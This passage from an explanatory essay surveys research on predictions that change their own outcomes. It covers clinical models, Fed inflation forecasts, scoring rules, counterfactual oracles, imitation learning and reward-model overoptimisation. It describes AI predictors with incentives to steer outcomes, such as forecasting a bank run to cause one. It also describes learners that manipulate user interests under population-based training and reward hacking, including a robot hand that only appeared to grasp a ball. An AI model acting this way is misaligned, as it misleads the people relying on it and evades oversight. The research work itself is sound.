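| Those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
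| Those with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a successful validation study can't rule out harm. The harm doesn't require unusual treatments either. When van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for a range of plausible treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, including some where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The table isn't a general diagnostic tool, because real models use many features and doctors' earlier decisions usually varied between patients, and the proof covers neither case.

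Checking calibration would catch the problem in the first example. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it forecasts, and the model in that example forecasts 50% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it did not change outcomes, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect. So a model that was calibrated before deployment and improves outcomes must be miscalibrated afterward.

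The usual response to lost calibration is to retrain the model, which would hide the harm again. The retrained model would forecast 20% survival for group A, still below the 60% threshold, so the hospital would keep withholding treatment and 20% of the group would survive. The model would be calibrated and performatively stable. The new records would contain no treated patients from group A, so nobody could learn from them that treatment would raise survival to 50%.

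Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that guidance from American and European medicines regulators seems to focus on monitoring predictive performance. They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

### Useful warnings that look wrong

A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a model whose predictions helped it prevent heart attacks. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack when the hospital treats no one. A model that identifies the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. When the hospital starts treating the high-risk group, only 10 of them have a heart attack. Both groups now have the same rate, so the model's AUC falls to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

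A better treatment would make the model look even worse. If only 5 high-risk patients had a heart attack, the AUC would be 0.41, as if the model ranked patients in the wrong order, even though the treatment had prevented 35 heart attacks. If a hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, the number of heart attacks would rise again.

### Why a rational forecaster may be biased

Economists usually take persistent bias in forecasts as evidence that the forecaster is irrational, or that errors in one direction are worse for the forecaster than errors in the other. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) offers a third explanation. A forecaster who wants only to minimise squared error may still choose a biased forecast if how a policymaker will react to it is hard to predict.

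In their model, inflation equals θ + a + noise, where θ is what inflation would be without any policy response and a is the effect of the policymaker's action. In the simplest version, the policymaker applies

a = x × (target − forecast),

where x is the strength of the reaction. The forecaster knows θ and the target. The forecaster also knows the mean μ and variance τ² of x, but not the value x will take.

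Suppose θ is 6% and the target is 2%. The central bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast (x = 0) or to react strongly (x = 2). If the forecast is 4%, inflation will be either 6% or 2%. The average is 4%, so the forecast is unbiased, but it is always wrong by 2 points and its expected squared error is 4. If the forecast is 3.6%, inflation will be either 6% or 2.8%. The average is 4.4%, so the forecast is too low by 0.8 points on average, but its expected squared error is only 3.2. The lower forecast leads to a smaller reaction, which makes inflation less variable and easier to predict.

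In general, under this rule, average inflation exceeds the best forecast by

τ²/(τ² + (μ + 1)²) × (θ − target).

The forecaster therefore biases the forecast towards the target, predicting too little inflation when θ is above it and too much when θ is below it. The bias disappears if τ² is zero, because the forecaster can then allow for the reaction exactly. It also disappears if the policymaker ignores the forecast. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias persists even if the policymaker understands it and can therefore work out θ from the forecast. Their equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates the other, exists only if τ² is at most 1/4.

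A standard test of forecasts regresses the outcome on the forecast. Without feedback, a rational forecaster who minimises squared error should produce a slope of 1. With feedback and a policymaker who anticipates the shading, the slope can take almost any value. At μ = 0.98 and τ² = 0.1 it is −0.22, so higher forecasts precede lower inflation. At μ = 1 it is zero, because the policymaker hits the target on average whatever the forecast. In the server pool, successful control hid the relation between demand and load in the same way.

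The inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for its policy committee, long known as the Green Book, have both peculiarities. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu averaged the errors of the four-quarter-ahead forecasts over ten-year windows and found long periods of bias whose direction changed. The regression slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. It was clearly negative by the mid-2000s, and then indistinguishable from zero until the data end in 2016.

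These patterns are consistent with feedback but don't establish that feedback caused them, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that theirs is the only explanation. Carlos Capistrán earlier attributed the changes in bias to changes in how the Fed weighed overpredictions against underpredictions, and other economists have concluded that the forecasts stopped being rational. The feedback model allows such a wide range of slopes that the observed slopes can't test it without separate estimates of μ and τ² for each period, which Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu leave to future research. It is also unclear how far the staff anticipate the committee's reaction, since they begin from an assumed path for interest rates. The patterns do weaken the case for irrationality, because a test that ignores feedback would reject even a perfectly rational forecaster's forecasts.

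### What an accuracy score rewards

The Fed's staff in this model influence policy only to reduce their own errors. Whether a trained predictor would do the same depends partly on how its developers score it. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Squared error is a strictly proper rule when the forecast can't affect the outcome. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

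(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. As in the biased-coin example, a forecaster who can change q can lower the second term by making the event more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. If the published probability is p, the actual probability is

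p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run, but a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error. It makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.054, while the forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09. A predictor that minimised its expected error would therefore forecast a 100% chance of a run and very probably cause one.

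To see where the incentive comes from, consider a small increase in p. If β is the feedback strength at that forecast, the expected squared error changes at a rate of

2(p − q) + β(1 − 2p).

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the current probability, and the second rewards changing the probability itself. If the best forecast is strictly between 0% and 100%, the two terms cancel there, which gives p − q = β(p − 1/2). It is then accurate only if β is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%. With β = 0.5, the error can reach 25 percentage points.

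Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where only one forecast would come true, yet another forecast scores better. For a randomly chosen smooth relation between forecast and outcome, under mild conditions, the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is accurate. In their simulations of 948 random linear relations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

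With only two outcomes and a known limit on β, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small, but it penalizes equal misreports very unequally. Suppose β is at most 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point. Under the exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof, a small misreport when the true probability is 2/3 is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport at 1/2. They prove that every rule that guarantees such small errors has this kind of imbalance. A predictor trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only near some probabilities. If several forecasts would come true, the rule also rewards the predictor for choosing either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule makes the error arbitrarily small.

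Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, is more optimistic about a narrower model in which the person using the forecasts can also audit them. Strictly proper scoring rules still fail to deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of other scoring rules does deter it.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by predicting what would happen under each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. If policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works, no single forecast can be correct. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it is correct whatever the policymakers do. This works because the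 forecast affects cases only through distancing. If people also stayed at home after reading the forecast, the number of cases without a distancing order would depend on the forecast too.

Forecasts that guide decisions are hard to score because only the chosen action produces an outcome. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The first has a true chance of 50% and the second 25%. An honest forecaster leads the manager to the first project and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, and correctly gives the second 25%, leads the manager to the second and scores better, with an expected squared error of about 0.19. The forecast for the second project is perfectly calibrated, and the manager cannot learn from the results that the first was twice as likely to succeed.

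Boeken and colleagues prove that conventional scoring rules fail in general for forecasts of this kind, and describe two ways out.

- The manager can pay the forecaster according to how the chosen project turns out. The forecaster then wants the manager to choose the better project, but any false forecasts that rank the projects correctly earn the same. To encourage accuracy as well, the manager can add a small bonus for it, worth less than the difference between the projects.
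- The manager can penalise only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², by estimating q(1 − q) from repeated outcomes and subtracting it. In the bank example this would give the forecast of 100% a penalty of 0.003 and each accurate forecast a penalty of zero.

The second method requires at least two outcomes for each action taken under the same forecast, so it suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a newspaper predicting one bank run. It removes the reward for steering but does not penalize steering, so the forecaster who misled the manager would get the same zero penalty as an honest one. In the bank example, the method treats forecasts of 10% and 90% as equally good.

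### Training that rewards influence and training that permits it

A predictor can affect outcomes even when its training doesn't favour forecasts that do so. When engineers fit a model to recorded outcomes, the records don't change as they adjust the model's parameters, so the fitting follows only the term 2(p − q) and ignores β(1 − 2p). In the bank example, retraining from any forecast above 60% leads to 90%, and from any forecast below 60% to 10%. Retraining may therefore settle on the forecast that causes more bank runs, but which one it reaches depends on where it started, not on which scores better.

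Training rewards predictors for influencing outcomes if it compares them by their errors after their forecasts have taken effect. For example, a company might run several versions of a model, each with its own users, and keep the one with the lowest error. This favours versions that make their own users easier to predict, as well as versions that model their users better.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast. Repeated retraining, small gradient steps and no-regret learning all do this, so none of them rewards choosing one accurate forecast over another. Prediction markets also come close to an accurate forecast if each trader has little influence on the price.

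In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how people could safely use advanced language models as predictors. They assume the predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as good as possible and never worsens an early one to make later ones easier. They assume this because training alone doesn't reveal what a model has learned. One possibility they list is that the model is an agent trying to maximise its long-run predictive accuracy.

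Even a myopic predictor faces the problem of fixed points, which are forecasts that would come true if published. Suppose that printing a 10% forecast of a bank run in the newspaper would make the probability 10%, and printing a 90% forecast would make it 90%. Either forecast would then be the best possible prediction once printed. Myopia in this sense doesn't determine which one the model will choose, so someone would have to check whether a question has several such answers before relying on the model's reply.

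### Hidden incentives in the training method

A learner can also stop being myopic when engineers change the training method, even if they keep the same loss function. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not.

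In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. If that variance is normally 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes 1 from the next. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to make the future more predictable.

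The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a myopic objective, to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Learners often failed when the experimenters added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has made its own future easier gets better scores, so this selection process copies it. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

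Q-learning also cooperated without selection over longer periods. With no weight on future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of the second test. If an agent is equally likely to have cooperated or defected last time, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −0.5. But if it mostly repeats its last action, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperating then appears better, because the agent attributes to its current action a reward that its previous action produced. The unrecorded advertising campaign misled the server-pool engineer in much the same way.

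Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster, and that mix typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it, so only fairly capable learners seem to have exploited the incentive.

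The experimenters tried to remedy this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of any change it made. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with 10 learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in the recommender.

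The experiments show that the choice of algorithm can determine whether a learner exploits its influence. They are weak evidence about how often this happens in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into each environment and used very small models. For a large language model, the incentive to exploit influence probably differs between stages of training. While the model learns from a fixed collection of text, its predictions can't change the next word, so β is zero. If developers later select or reward versions of the model according to how people respond to them, this can favour versions that influence those responses. We can't tell how strongly from the theorems on scoring rules or from these small experiments.

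### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

If a predictor is rewarded for influence only because its forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them, developers could remove that reward by scoring the predictor only when nobody has seen its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Occasionally, a random event erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system later compares the erased answer with what happened and rewards the oracle accordingly, while answers that people read receive no reward.

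The oracle then does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If a bank run has a 30% chance of happening when the newspaper prints no forecast, the best answer is 30%. The oracle gains nothing by announcing that a run is certain, because readers never see the answers that are scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of causes and effects, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

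When the newspaper prints the forecast of 30%, the probability of a run falls to 24.6%. The forecast was accurate for a world without a forecast, and readers have to work out how publishing it changes the probability. This is an advantage in a warning because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. But a controller can't use such a forecast to compare 10 servers with 15.

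Armstrong and O'Rorke point out several limits themselves. The scoring system must be able to check the answer after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must give that treatment even when the answer is erased, or the oracle won't be rewarded for accuracy. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Forecasts would then influence the scored outcomes again.

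The method is also slow and sometimes harmful. If the system erases 1% of answers, the oracle must answer 10,000 questions to receive 100 scores. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but withholds more warnings, and each erased warning leaves people exposed to a danger that the oracle may have predicted. People who expected an answer and didn't get one may also behave unusually, in which case the oracle learns to predict that unusual behaviour.

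A model's forecasts can change outcomes even when the model isn't rewarded for changing them. The hospital's model forecast 50% survival for group A because that was the rate when everyone received treatment, and nothing in its training rewarded it for changing the outcome. Scoring it only on treated patients whose doctors never saw the forecast would have confirmed that it was accurate, but thirty more patients would still have died when doctors used it to decide whom to treat.

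## What simulation experiments find when a learned model takes control

Unlike the hospital's model, a learned controller can fail even when no person reacts to its output. Researchers study such failures mainly in simulation, where they can let a bad controller crash and then start again.

### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert's actions and train a policy to reproduce them. If the policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, the damage over T steps can be of the order of εT², although the error rate alone suggests about εT mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

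Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do, so it meets the same situations as in its training data. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore at most the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's data. Over all T steps, these chances add up to at most εT. After the mistake, the policy may be in a situation the expert never encountered, and nothing in its training limits how badly it acts there. If the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, the rest of the task can add at most T to the total penalty. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

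A car that never gets back on the road after a mistake shows this growth. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 steps on the expert's data. When it drives itself for 100 steps, it averages 4.9 steps off the road. Over 200 steps, it averages 18.8 steps off the road, nearly four times as many.

Mistakes add much less to the total cost if they are easy to undo. Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and suppose one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert drives from the next step on. Ross and colleagues imagine handing the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert drives throughout. Each handover changes the expected cost by at most u times the error rate at that step, so the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT. If the expert can steer back within three steps,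 u is about 3, and the limit for the car in the example is only about 0.3 over 100 steps. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again.

To benefit from the lower limit, engineers need a policy that rarely errs in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues' method, called Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, collects training data in those situations:

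1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is the no-regret method that made the forecasts settle in the outage example. If the loss is strongly convex, the method guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the situations it causes as the best single policy would do on all the data collected. But that best policy may be poor. For example, if the engineers use a linear steering rule and no linear rule can reproduce the expert's recoveries, more rounds won't help.

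Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear rule turned a 25 × 19 pixel image into a steering command five times a second. When the rule learned only from a person's laps, more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images a round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

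The same weakness appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that learned only from this expert often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of how to get past one from close up. DAgger's policies did encounter those positions in training, and after 20 rounds the best of them travelled about 3,000 units on average in stages roughly 4,250 units long.

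The benefit is smaller when a policy has little influence on its own inputs. A program that reads handwritten words one letter at a time can use its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, the program got 82% of letters right without this help, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letters, and 85.5% after training with DAgger, which used the program's own guesses.

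DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation, including those that only a bad driver gets into. It also needs a safe place for half-trained policies to make mistakes, such as the racing game, which puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

### A network trained on small movements

Lippi replaces the expert with measurements that the controller makes while it runs. His test system is a simulated joint like that of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot, whose angle x in radians follows

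x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + noise,

where u is the control action. Without control, the joint moves away from zero, and the cubic term pushes harder the further it goes. A standard controller, which reacts to the tracking error and its rate of change, first follows a small target movement of 0.3 radians either way for 150 steps. Lippi trains a network with eight hidden units on the errors that remain. The network then adds a correction to the standard controller's action while the joint follows a much larger movement.

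The network made the joint diverge in 64 of 100 runs when its parameters were frozen. The table averages the other 36 runs. The tracking error is a mean square, so its square root gives a typical error in radians.

| Controller | Tracking error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller alone | 0.2037 | 0.45 |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 | 0.35 |
| With network that keeps learning, in bounded steps | 0.0044 | 0.07 |
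| With network that learns too slowly | 0.7096 | 0.84 |
| With network that learns too fast, in unbounded steps | 19.3110 | 4.39 |

The frozen network looks better than the standard controller here because the table leaves out the 64 of 100 runs in which the network failed. Lippi excluded those runs because their errors were undefined or infinite. If the standard controller did equally well in all 100 runs, the frozen network would be worse on average if its mean error in the 64 missing runs exceeded 0.25. The other rows cover the same 36 runs, so they don't show how well continued learning copes with the noise that made the frozen network diverge.

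The average for slow learning, at a rate of 0.01, may be misleading too. Its variance across runs was 14.0, which is very large for a mean error of 0.71. Thirty-five runs with an error of about 0.09 and one with an error of about 22.5 would produce both figures. If that is what happened, slow learning usually beat the frozen network but failed badly once. Fast learning, at a rate of 0.5, failed consistently, typically missing by 4.4 radians in a joint that can move only 5 radians either way.

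The learning rate has an upper limit because large steps overshoot. Near its minimum, a loss with curvature L has a slope of L times the distance from the minimum. A learning step at rate g therefore multiplies that distance by 1 − gL, which brings the parameters closer only if g is below 2/L. Lippi proves a general version of this limit, on the condition that the joint settles much faster than the network learns. Computing L while the system runs is impractical, so in the experiment he capped each gradient's size at 0.5, a rule of thumb that the proof doesn't cover.

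Lippi also tested whether identification bias, which arises when recorded actions follow unrecorded noise, explained the failure. He removed it with Dual Input-Output Parameterization and froze the resulting model. The model still failed, with a tracking error of 0.2122 and a 48% error in the size of the movement. Lippi doesn't state how many runs these figures cover. There may also have been little bias to remove, because by his own indicator the original network's output correlated only 4% as strongly with the noisy control signal as with the clean target.

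A traditional adaptive controller without a neural network had an error of 0.0062, close to the 0.0044 of the network that kept learning. In this system, continued adaptation seems to matter much more than a network's flexibility.

Lippi says the frozen network failed because its own actions shifted the joint away from the states in its training data, but he also changed the target movement. At 0.3 radians, the cubic term adds 0.004 to the next angle, about a sixth of the noise's standard deviation. At 1 radian it adds 0.15, 37 times as much. The calibration data therefore contained almost no evidence of the cubic term, and the network would have mispredicted large movements even if another controller had produced them. A test that kept the small target after freezing the network would isolate the effect of the network's actions.

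### A forecasting model used as a controller

In *Control Foundation Models Across Changing Block Diagrams*, Okamoto, Hoshino and Inoue (2026) compared two models with nearly equal forecasting accuracy on the same system. One was Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon pretrained on many kinds of time series. The other started from Chronos-2's parameters but also received a diagram showing which signals affect which.

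The experiment used 1,000 recordings of a simulated unstable linear system, 800 of them for training and 100 for testing. In each recording, a test signal that switched between −1 and 1 drove the system at first, and then a controller that used the system's equations took over. The input affected the output throughout, but the output affected the input only after the controller took over, and the second model's diagram changed accordingly.

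After fine-tuning on these recordings, both models forecast the system's output with a typical error of 0.029. Okamoto and colleagues then used each model as a controller. At every step, the model forecast the next 16 inputs, and the simulator applied the first one and added the resulting output to the history. This is imitation learning, because the models had learned to forecast what the original controller would do. After a few steps, much of the history came from the model's own actions.

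In 100 test runs of 512 steps each, the output's typical distance from its target of zero was 11.05 under Chronos-2 and 1.27 under the model with the diagram. In the example run that Okamoto and colleagues plot, Chronos-2 kept the system swinging widely, while the other model brought it to rest almost as well as the original controller.

The second model's training settings were chosen using its results on the test runs, and the same settings were then used for Chronos-2. This favours the second model but doesn't explain the gap, because its worst result across six settings (7.93) was still better than the best for Chronos-2 (10.03). A more serious limitation is that only the second model was given information about when the controller took over, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from its design and how much from that information. The experiment also covers only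 one system.

The models' accuracy in forecasting inputs was also a poor guide to how well they controlled the system. Among the six versions of each model, the one that forecast inputs most accurately was the second-worst controller.

| Version | Error in forecasting inputs | Output's distance from zero under its control |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, most accurate input forecasts | 1.60 | 152.5 |
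| Chronos-2, best control | 1.69 | 10.0 |
| Model with diagram, most accurate input forecasts | 0.19 | 7.8 |
| Model with diagram, best control | 0.78 | 1.27 |

For the model with the diagram, the test signal probably explains this. The signal supplied 192 of the 448 inputs in each forecasting test. A model that forecast zero for those and predicted every later input perfectly would have an error of 0.65. The version that scored 0.19 must therefore have learned to predict the test signal, which does not help control the system.

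### Accurate models that control badly

Researchers had already found such a mismatch in controllers that plan with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers train the model to predict one step ahead, but the planner uses it to earn as much reward as possible. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward its planner earned. Planners tended to earn more reward when their models were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour, but accuracy on data spread across all possible states and actions had no clear relation to reward.

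They also found that as they trained cart models on data from the whole range of states, the planner's reward peaked at a very different point in training from the one where prediction error was lowest. Engineers who stop training when prediction error stops falling can therefore miss the best controller.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that was accurate but controlled badly. They started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. Their search favoured changes that made the controller worse and heavily penalised any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the model's predictions had a large effect. This shows that a model can be accurate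 and still control badly, but not how often ordinary training produces such models, because Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for one.

A planner can select states where its model is wrong even when no one is searching for errors. Suppose a model correctly predicts the reward in 99 out of 100 states, where it is at most 1, but predicts a reward of 10 in the last state, where the real reward is zero. A planner that can reach any state will choose the last one every time. The model is therefore 99% accurate on states drawn at random but always wrong about the state the planner chooses. This is the optimizer's curse, except that the planner also moves the system into the state where the model is wrong.

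*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes this risk and its opposite, in which an agent's actions never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Its method trains the model and the policy together on one objective, a lower limit on the real reward. An algorithm loosely based on this method performed about as well as earlier ones, and better on some tasks that required difficult exploration. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler correction, giving more weight to training data closer to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance.

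Two years after Eysenbach and colleagues' paper, Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed the proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still considered it unresolved how best to train the model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent performs a single task, because the model needs to be accurate only in the states that the task involves, but that it becomes critical when the environment changes. Lippi's joint fits this pattern, since his network predicted small movements well and failed on large ones.

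### Optimising against a learned reward

A model's estimate of what counts as success can also be wrong. Developers of language models often can't write down what makes a good reply, so they fit a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They then select or train for replies with high scores, which favours replies that the reward model overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

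They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of replies and the original one. For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward was close to

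- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method.

In both formulas, the gain rises and then falls. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so developers who monitor only that score can't tell when the replies start getting worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

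Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in those data, the proxy may still score longer replies higher where they are no longer better. Normally distributed errors that are independent of true quality can't explain the fall.

Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, although this result may depend on the training settings.

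Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, an approach similar to DAgger in imitation learning. Suppose they divide the optimisation into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single round by b·d·ln k. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later research, where repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought diminishing gains.

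### Later evidence on reward models

Later experiments found the same problem with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

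*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a reply. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent that searches for information earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward was about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer outputs didn't fix this, and the paper attributes the drop to the structure of the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simpler fault. A reward model had learned to score replies containing apologies highly, so the language model produced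 more and more of them, and training collapsed.

But an inaccurate reward model doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-authors, in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

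Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies, and comparisons can't help anyone choose among replies they don't include. If a share p of all replies suits a given prompt, the average gain from choosing can't exceed

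σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

for the same reason that the highest of n noisy estimates is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations too high. The divergence K sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM). With less divergence they miss possible gains, and with more they risk over-optimising.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which rule is better. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Under both rules, extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing M 500-fold,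 from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

### What simulations isolate and leave out

Okamoto and colleagues started every controller from the same state with the same noise, so luck can't explain the differences between controllers. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, which can score any number of outputs consistently, so they could track the true reward far past its peak. Human judges would likely have been too expensive for this.

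The gold model also removes a source of error, because real judges sometimes prefer a reply that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from the labels, so they miss any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If so, results with a gold model may not carry over to people.

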